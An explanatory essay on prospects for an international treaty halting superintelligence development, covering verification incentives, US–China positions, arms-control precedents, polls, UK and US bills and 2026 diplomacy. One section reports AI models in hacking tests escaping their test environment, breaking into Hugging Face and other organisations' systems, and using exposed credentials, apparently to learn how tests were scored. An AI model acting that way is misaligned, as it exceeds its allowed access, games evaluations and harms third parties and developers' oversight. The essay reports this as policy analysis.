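Governments don't have to agree about the risk of frontier AI to halt its development if they can catch one another cheating. Suppose a state values a mutual halt at 0 and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. If its rival halts, racing in secret brings a gain of 10 if there is no catastrophe and a loss of 90 if there is one, for an expected value of 5 (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90). If being caught stops the project and brings a loss of 5, cheating is worse than halting when the chance of detection is above one half. The table shows how this threshold changes with the state's estimate of the risk.

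| Risk the state sees | Value of an open race between equals | Value of secret racing if never caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 5 | 50% |
| 8% | −2.6 | 2 | 29% |
| 10% | −4.5 | 0 | None |

A state that puts the danger below about 5.3% prefers an open race to a mutual halt, so it would need some other reason to join, such as payment or pressure. Once it had joined, inspections could make it comply if they were likely enough to catch cheating, even if it saw no danger at all. Verification matters most between 5.3% and 10%, where each state wants a mutual halt but would cheat if it could. Above 10%, verification mainly reassures each side about the other.

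The penalty also has to be credible. The United States and China could each ignore many sanctions, and the only punishment either can be sure of is that its rival will start racing too. That would leave a state 2.6 worse off if it put the risk at 8%, and it would take a 43% chance of being caught to deter it. If the state put the risk at 5%, the rival's racing would be no punishment, because the state would slightly prefer a race to the halt.

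A state's decision to cheat also depends on how quickly rivals would notice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a model in which the first state to cheat has about a 50% chance of winning if rivals notice quickly, and a much higher chance if they don't. If winning is worth twice as much as continued cooperation and losing is worth nothing, a state gains nothing on average by cheating when rivals notice quickly, whatever the risk of catastrophe. But if they notice so late that the cheater has a 90% chance of winning, cheating is worthwhile unless the risk of catastrophe is above 44%. Small sites are hard to find, so inspectors may not notice in time, and a treaty would still need considerable shared fear of catastrophe.

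### What Washington and Beijing stand to gain and lose

The American government has said that it does not want a halt. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes President Trump telling Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the technology was "almost completely good" and that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so he may not have ASI in mind.

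His position makes sense for a leader who sees a small risk and expects to win. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Nicolas Miailhe, who organises talks between governments and AI companies, writes in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. If the United States would win a race 80% of the time, a rough guess from those shares, then in the illustration it would prefer a mutual halt to a race only if it put the risk above 8.2%, and China only if it put the risk above 2.2%.

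If losing to the other power were scored as −10, as bad as winning is good, the American figure would fall to 6.3%. China would prefer a mutual halt at any level of risk. China might also gain more directly, because the MIRI draft would normally let members buy AI chips, and the United States now restricts their sale to China.

But President Xi Jinping has not asked for a halt either. He told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In July he said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He has encouraged open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own, The Daily Jagran reports. Those aims are hard to reconcile with a treaty that would forbid researchers from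 publishing better methods. Roussel and colleagues also mention that the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing ASI.

China's position may seem odd for a country that is behind in AI. Its leaders may think superintelligence is distant, or expect AI to bring economic growth whoever leads. They may also doubt that America would honor an agreement. Neither China's leader nor America's has said publicly how likely he thinks extinction is, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

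The American and Chinese governments have made agreements that require them to give up less than a halt would. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence". The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the talks to cover methods for testing models before release, but warned that the countries' interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments had already agreed in 2024 that AI should not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its behalf, so each has reason to keep that promise whatever the other does. The promise is therefore weak evidence that they would give up something valuable.

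Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because experts and voters worry more about AI and governments have set up safety institutes. That is good evidence of rising concern, but the model depends on what leaders believe and want. They acknowledge that parties also compete for power at home, and that a four-year election cycle can reward decisions that harm the country in the long run.

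### Smaller states and the Baruch Plan

Most countries have no realistic chance of winning the AI race but would share the risk of extinction, so they have more reason than the great powers to want a general halt. Their objections are more likely to be about lost economic growth and having no vote on the limits in the MIRI draft.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join, either to gain security and access to permitted computing or to avoid sanctions. This seems likely for countries that depend on American or Chinese trade. A few might profit by staying out. Companies can generally avoid a local ban by moving, as Aguirre notes, so a country with cheap power and its own chips could host them until the treaty's members acted against it.

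Some people want "middle powers" to take the lead. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the term has no settled definition but usually refers to countries with considerable economic, military or diplomatic weight that are not superpowers. Miailhe suggests that they pool their researchers and computers in joint safety programmes, which would give them more influence over standards and a role in verification. This would help them monitor the great powers but would not make those powers halt frontier development.

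The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have leverage over chips. If they all refused to supply machines, memory and processors for frontier AI, neither the United States nor China could easily replace those supplies. But companies could keep using the chips they already own, and the United States could retaliate, since the Dutch machines contain American parts and all four suppliers rely on American military support. The four are therefore more likely to strengthen a treaty that the United States already wants than to force the United States into one.

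Rufo Guerreschi, president of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, says that even a perfect treaty among 100 nations would not matter without the United States and China. His small group tries to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to take the lead on a treaty with Xi. He reasons that Trump is the one to persuade because Xi has repeatedly called for global governance of AI. But Xi has called for cooperation and wider access to AI, which he could want without supporting a ban.

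The United States proposed the original Baruch Plan to the United Nations in 1946. An international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and no state could have vetoed punishments for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the existing weapons destroyed first.

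According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. The review cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. They think a broad AI agreement is similarly unlikely until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint.

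A modern Baruch Plan could fail as the original did if it froze one country's advantage. An immediate halt would leave American companies with the best permitted models and most of the chips, which China might resent. The United States might object that the lead it gave up was worth much more than the advantage it kept. Drafters could make the exchange fairer by having both countries admit inspectors and stop large training runs on the same day, and by giving China reliable access to chips for permitted uses.

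### Why earlier treaties held or failed

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) cites several arms-control treaties and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as precedents for the draft. He uses them to answer the charge that regulating AI development is crazy, but says they do not show that it would be easy. The treaties worked for different reasons.

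| Treaty | Why many states complied | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear powers kept their weapons; others got nuclear energy and often an ally's protection | Four states have the bomb outside it |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Most states saw little military use for the weapons | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspections, and trade limits on non-members | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
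| Montreal Protocol | Affordable substitutes, aid to poorer countries and trade limits | Some illegal production |

An AI halt would require the most from the leading countries, which would have to stop the work in which they are ahead, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required little of countries that already had nuclear weapons. The NPT's bargain, in which other countries forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to nuclear energy, is easier to copy, since a halt could offer members access to existing AI.

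The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen without inspections. The Soviet Union was a founding member when the treaty came into force in 1975, but there was no agency to check compliance. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

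Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe the United States had given up its own biological weapons, although it had renounced them in 1969. If Soviet leaders thought the same, they were acting as the illustration predicts a state will when it expects its rival to race. Reliable inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme, but they might also have reassured Soviet leaders that the United States had stopped.

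The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, and by 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. The convention also limits trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, which gave American chemical companies a reason to support joining. But inspectors can only verify the destruction of weapons they know about. Syria joined in 2013, hid part of its programme, and used chemical weapons again. Members can demand a challenge inspection, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Members of an AI treaty might also avoid demanding inspections, even if no country had a veto, because accusing a powerful country is politically risky.

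The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful of the four. Almost every country joined, and production of the worst ozone-destroying chemicals largely ended. But the incentives to join were much better than they would be for an AI halt. American officials estimated that the benefits to the United States, mainly fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the costs. Manufacturers could also sell substitutes, whereas nothing permitted under an AI halt would replace ASI for someone who wanted its full benefits. Cheating could also be detected from a distance by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret training run. In 2018 scientists noticed in air measurements that someone was still making a banned chemical, and later traced much of it to eastern China.

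Miailhe draws a lesson from how the Montreal Protocol began. In 1985 governments signed a convention that only set common definitions and a way to share data. Scientists announced the ozone hole seven weeks later, and governments agreed to binding limits within about two years. AI diplomacy could develop the same way, but the ozone hole was a warning that people could measure and survive. Anyone who expects the first clear sign of ASI's danger to be fatal would need binding limits in place before it appears.

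Scher concedes several differences between AI and the earlier cases. Private companies build AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. More powerful AI is more useful and more dangerous, so it is harder to ban the harm and keep the benefit. Many people do not yet see AI as dangerous. The money at stake is also much greater. He puts the market for ozone-destroying chemicals in the 1980s at about $10 billion and Nvidia's stock at $4 trillion. This compares sales with the value of a company, but he is clearly right about the difference in scale.

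Private ownership is probably the least serious of these differences, because governments can regulate private companies, which also made the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol. The lack of shared fear is more serious. Scher notes that a misaligned ASI would kill its makers, while a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage. This difference is a strong reason to sign, but only for a government that already expects ASI to be misaligned.

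### Can a treaty do what is asked of it?

Some readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book think a treaty is absurdly weak for the danger the book describes. They compare it to asking a homeowners' association to condemn violence when drug cartels are about to fight in the street. They say a response equal to the threat would be a world government, or a worldwide hunt for everyone who knows how to build advanced AI.

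This criticism is fair for a treaty that contains only promises, as the Soviet biological programme showed. But the comparison overlooks that in an AI treaty, the rivals themselves would sign, inspect one another and control most of the chips. These arrangements may be enough if both rivals want to stop and fear only that the other won't. If either would rather race, the critics are right, and the treaty will fail unless other countries can change its mind.

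The critics also say that any workable plan must make dangerous AI unprofitable. A halt would remove much of the profit, because investors would be unlikely to pay for a large data centre whose main purpose was illegal. But it would not stop a government that paid for its own project.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more moderately against relying on treaties, saying that international institutions are weakening and that controlling AI conflicts with national sovereignty. It recommends that the United States focus on governing AI at home, so that the country is ready if a brief chance for cooperation comes. Supporters of a halt can accept most of this, since the MIRI draft also relies on national agencies for enforcement. They would add that negotiators should have a treaty text ready too, because governments may have little time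 to write one if a crisis changes their minds.

Scher describes how a treaty might fail without anyone openly breaking it. American and Chinese officials learn that inspectors will soon collect their chips, and each government quietly sets some aside, along with a few of its best scientists, in case the other does the same. Both might do this even if they sincerely want the halt. A treaty that takes a year to come into force would give them a year to do it, so the two governments would need to let inspectors start counting chips during negotiations.

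## Steps toward adoption, 2023 to 2026

When Scher and colleagues published the MIRI draft in November 2025, they acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist. An appendix describes six stages through which governments might work up to such an agreement. They call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, but it is detailed enough to compare with actual events.

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration on responsible AI. They give up certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Each country starts tracking chips and AI research at home, and researchers begin work on verification.
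2. Secure channels connect senior officials. Once a year the two governments tell each other in confidence what their most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they use and where the data centres are. They also give advance notice of large training runs.
3. The two governments negotiate the binding limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the delay to work on alignment and on the social and political problems that ASI would cause.
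6. They build superintelligence safely.

The path has no explicit limit on training before stage four, when the whole agreement takes effect at once. Negotiators could add an interim cap in stage three, set at the size of the largest run so far. It would cost companies far less than the Strict Threshold, and inspectors could practise on a few huge sites before they had to look for small ones. The second stage also carries a risk, because a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets for sabotage. This risk matters less for the largest sites, which satellites can already see.

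### Statements and opinion polls, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but they did not call for specific measures. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate, but accepted no limits on its development. Scher and colleagues think the first stage could build on the 2024 agreement between the United States and China on nuclear weapons. Summit diplomacy then weakened in February 2025, when the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement of a summit in Paris.

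The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, of October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in". The institute had also organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed the 2025 statement, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Miotti points to the political range of the signatories, from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

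The statement is not binding and does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. Its second condition goes further than the MIRI draft, which would let the United States and China end the halt without consulting the public. People with views as different as Bannon's and Rice's could sign the statement and still disagree about admitting Chinese inspectors to American data centres. The signatures show that the goal has wide appeal, but they are weak evidence of support for the means of achieving it. Scher and colleagues published their draft the following month, partly to show what such a prohibition would involve.

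Polls give some idea of how close "strong public buy-in" might be. The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans in 2023. In 2025, YouGov polled Britons for ControlAI, and the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of Americans. Gallup also polled Americans that year with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
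|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023, 2,444 US adults | Pause some kinds of AI research? | 51% for, 25% against |
| YouGov for ControlAI | January 2025, about 2,300 British adults | Ban the development of AI smarter than humans? | 60% for |
| Gallup | April–May 2025, about 3,100 US adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% for; 9% preferred speed |
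| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | Should anyone develop superhuman AI, and when? | 64% never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable; 5% for fast, unregulated development |

Two of these sponsors campaign for a ban, and the 64% combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it once it was safe. Even so, respondents expressed more caution than enthusiasm on all four questions, which were worded differently.

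The four polls reveal little about whether people would support a halt if they were told its drawbacks. Only Gallup mentioned one, the mild drawback of slower development in exchange for rules, and support remained high. But about four in five people in the same survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which a treaty with China would make difficult. None of the pollsters asked people to weigh a halt against delayed medical advances, losses in their pension funds or foreign inspectors. All four polls were conducted before the incidents of summer 2026.

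Telling a pollster that you favour a ban takes less effort than protesting for one. About 60 people came when the campaign group PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. Visitors to the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same pledge.

### Lobbying lawmakers

ControlAI puts most of its effort into persuading legislators. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer asked the British government to acknowledge publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These are also ControlAI's aims.

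The group then tried to work through existing legislation. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal, supported by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, to let the government shut AI systems down in an emergency. The proposal defines superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. If Parliament had accepted it, the term "superintelligence" might have entered the law for the first time, and a later ban could have reused the definition.

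Before introducing his own bill, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians who regarded superintelligence as a security threat and supported binding regulation of the most powerful AI. He wanted AI safety on the agenda of the G20 group of large economies, which Britain would chair in 2027. Some of the parliamentarians may still oppose a ban, since licensing would also be a form of binding regulation.

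ControlAI has also campaigned in Canada and the United States. Miotti says it has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. The bill would forbid superintelligence but would not restrict other AI development for defence and economic competition. He proposes to deal with other countries through bilateral agreements, "credible deterrence" and Western countries' leverage over chips. He says this does not require a global regulator.

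In the MIRI draft, by contrast, China would help govern the agreement from the first day. A coalition of Western countries would be easier to start and easier for American politicians to defend. But it would rely on chip controls to stop China, which already has many chips and is building its own supply chain. The coalition would also be threatening a nuclear power that had not agreed to anything.

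### What the summer's incidents changed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models escaped their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). OpenAI later found that they had also used exposed credentials on other public services. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

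The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had internet access they were not supposed to have, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests.

These incidents are evidence that AI systems can act outside their developers' control. They are weaker evidence for a halt, because the models were neither superintelligent nor trying to seize power, and better isolation would probably have prevented Anthropic's case. Still, Anthropic had good reason to notice its own break-ins, and it went back to look for them only after a competitor's became public.

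The incidents mattered politically because they drew attention to existing proposals. ControlAI had written its British bill by May, two months before the attack. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calling for the United Nations to intervene.

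Warnings from inside the industry added to the pressure. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. Miotti says that more than 70 members of Parliament called for a ban three days after Coxon's warning. Hubinger's number is a personal estimate, like those in the surveys of researchers, but politicians probably took it more seriously because he is responsible for preventing the outcome he fears.

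### The British bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign's own version of the text, defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to disable, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This is narrower than the everyday definition because it covers only systems that can threaten British security, but it is also broader because an AI that was brilliant at hacking and mediocre at everything else might qualify.

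The bill sets no limit on training compute. It restricts three kinds of "precursor" to ASI:

- **Resources.** Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, where known, for what purpose.
- **Skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against significantly improving a model's ability to launch cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology such as weapons.
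- **Accelerants.** It would be a crime to work intentionally on automating AI research.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked toward ASI could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the model destroyed. Having good intentions or following a voluntary safety code would not be a defence.

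The rule on skills could stop far more than superintelligence. The bill presumes that a developer ran a substantial risk of helping to create ASI if its model improves significantly in one of the listed skills. Better programming ability tends to make a model better at hacking, and developers usually measure the improvement after training. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored a risk a reasonable person would have taken seriously. Even so, a cautious company might stop training stronger general models in Britain. ControlAI may want that, but a minister would not expect it from the bill's short title. With a FLOP limit, the company would at least know in advance whether a training run was legal.

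The bill's offences apply only to activities in Britain, so it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face if the work had taken place wholly in the United States. It would probably affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, because organisational work in Britain can count as well as computing.

Section 32 of the bill would require the home secretary to seek an international agreement banning ASI, with inspections, a way for more countries to join and measures to induce them to do so. Ministers would have to convene an international meeting at least every six months and report to Parliament each year. They would have to involve Britain's four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), but could choose whether to involve China.

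The government would only have to seek an agreement, so a reluctant one could comply by holding meetings. The annual report would make this harder to hide, because the first one must set out the government's negotiating objectives. The compute registers are perhaps more useful, because they would give Britain the domestic tracking that Scher and colleagues include in their first stage, regardless of what other countries did.

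The government opposed the bill from the start. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day the bill was introduced that ministers might consider narrower measures on national security. A week later, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two houses, had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, and that the government had called it the wrong approach.

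MPs were due to debate the bill at its second reading on 13 November. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that bills from individual members rarely become law, mainly because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

Ministers also rejected a separate amendment by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, that would have created an emergency kill switch. LBC quotes a spokesperson as saying that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good objection to relying on a national switch, but it is also an argument for the international agreement that Sobel's bill would make the government pursue.

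### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Their press statement, quoted in RedState's hostile commentary *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), lists a permanent ban on developing and deploying superintelligence, a temporary pause on advanced AI, and an instruction to seek international agreements that would prevent superintelligence everywhere. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

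The pause would last until a federal regulator had established safety rules. As the press statement describes it, the rules need only exist, so a regulator under pressure from industry could end the pause by publishing weak ones. The ban on superintelligence has no end condition, so Congress would have to repeal it even if every scientist agreed that the danger had passed. The Statement on Superintelligence and the MIRI draft, by contrast, both allow for ASI once it is safe.

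The bill directs the American government to negotiate and does not try to legislate for other countries, so RedState's objection that the Senate has no authority over them does not apply. RedState also repeats a claim that the bill was written in London, but according to the TIME sentence it quotes as support, ControlAI wrote the British bill and was consulted on the American one.

Republicans control Congress, and Out-Law judged the proposal unlikely to advance because it conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session of Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Neither the British nor the American bill currently restricts anyone. Their main achievement is to give treaty supporters a legal text that a later government could adopt quickly.

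### A week at the United Nations

World leaders met in New York two months after the attack on Hugging Face. On 21 September the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and fuller disclosure of incidents.

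Nobody on this list proposed the MIRI draft or anything like it. A government can support human control of AI and still let its companies train larger models. Guterres spoke of pacing. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but asked every country for more: licences before development as well as release, criminal liability for executives, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets.

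Market exclusion is the most interesting of these for countries that cannot build frontier AI, because it doesn't require American or Chinese consent. A large market such as the European Union could cost a company significant revenue by excluding it. Exclusion would work less well against a company that wanted superintelligence more than sales, and it would not work against a military project.

### Washington's answer

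On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced talks with China on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel belongs to the second stage of the MIRI path. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, a swarm of AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power station and Beijing mistook this for an attack by the American government. The channel does not limit AI development, and its value will depend on whether officials report incidents that embarrass them.

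At home, Trump chose a voluntary arrangement that no court can enforce. He said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

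The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as mainly self-regulation and reports that the industry is divided. Leading figures at Anthropic and OpenAI are urging a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. All four companies signed, which they probably could not have done if the accord required any of them to slow down. The auditors could still be useful to a later treaty by getting companies used to outsiders examining their work, but only if they report to a government as well as to the company that pays them.

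### November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in China in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks, so neither side can point to a text the other accepted. A human could take part by approving each target or by approving a whole campaign in advance, and Bessent did not say which the leaders meant.

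On 23 November the United Nations and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, with just over 250 participants. At its close, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

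The summit's closing document is a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres wants compatible national rules, not a single global system. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to carry the proposal forward. Similar talks have a discouraging record. Shortly before the summit, governments that had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade extended those negotiations until 2028.

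Much of the summit concerned access to AI. Participants proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips, and Guterres hopes for about $3 billion in initial pledges to a fund that would help poorer countries use AI. Scher and colleagues include pooled resources in their second stage, so that countries can benefit from AI without separate national programmes. Chips shared in one declared building are also much easier to inspect than the same chips scattered among dozens of ministries and universities. Regional pools could therefore give smaller states a reason to join a treaty, provided that donors made inspection a condition from the start.

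Mottley also wants Barbados to be able to switch off any AI system it buys. Barbados could require this in its purchase contracts without a treaty, but that would protect it only from the systems it had bought.

France has tried to build a separate coalition. President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to accept its principles to enter a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If the signatories imposed this condition, the call would be the first of these declarations with a penalty.

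On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". Wang, who had co-written the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, warned that people might not keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path". He did not call for a ban, but Representative Yassamin Ansari did in response, writing that Congress could not wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Sanders renewed his own call the same day.

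### Progress along the staged path

Measured against the MIRI appendix, governments have done parts of the first stage and announced one element of the second.

| Stage | Step | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders | Partly reached: the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons and an unwritten one on military decisions |
| 1 | Promise not to start AI cyberattacks on vital services | No public promise |
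| 1 | Chip tracking at home | Barely begun: export inspections, a US bill on location checks and a supply-chain declaration without China |
| 1 | Research on verification | Under way, mostly outside government |
| 1 | Talks among interested countries | Under way at the UN and in Bridgetown |
| 2 | Secure channels between officials | Partly reached: incident channel announced |
| 2 | Yearly confidential disclosures and notice of large training runs | No public sign of either |
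| 3 | Negotiation of binding limits and joint tests of verification | Not begun |
| 4–6 | The agreement, work on making ASI safe, and its eventual construction | Not begun |

Some steps, particularly the confidential disclosures, could be happening in secret. Progress on the other steps in the table has been uneven, which the path did not account for. Countries such as Finland, Norway and Barbados have been the most willing to make declarations, but the later stages depend on two governments that have put very little in writing.

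Advance notice of training runs looks like the easiest next step, because it would not require either country to admit inspectors or give up any capability, and companies plan their largest runs months ahead. But the American government can only announce the runs it knows about. Scher and colleagues suggest that it set up confidential reporting from AI companies to officials, which it could do now without China's agreement.
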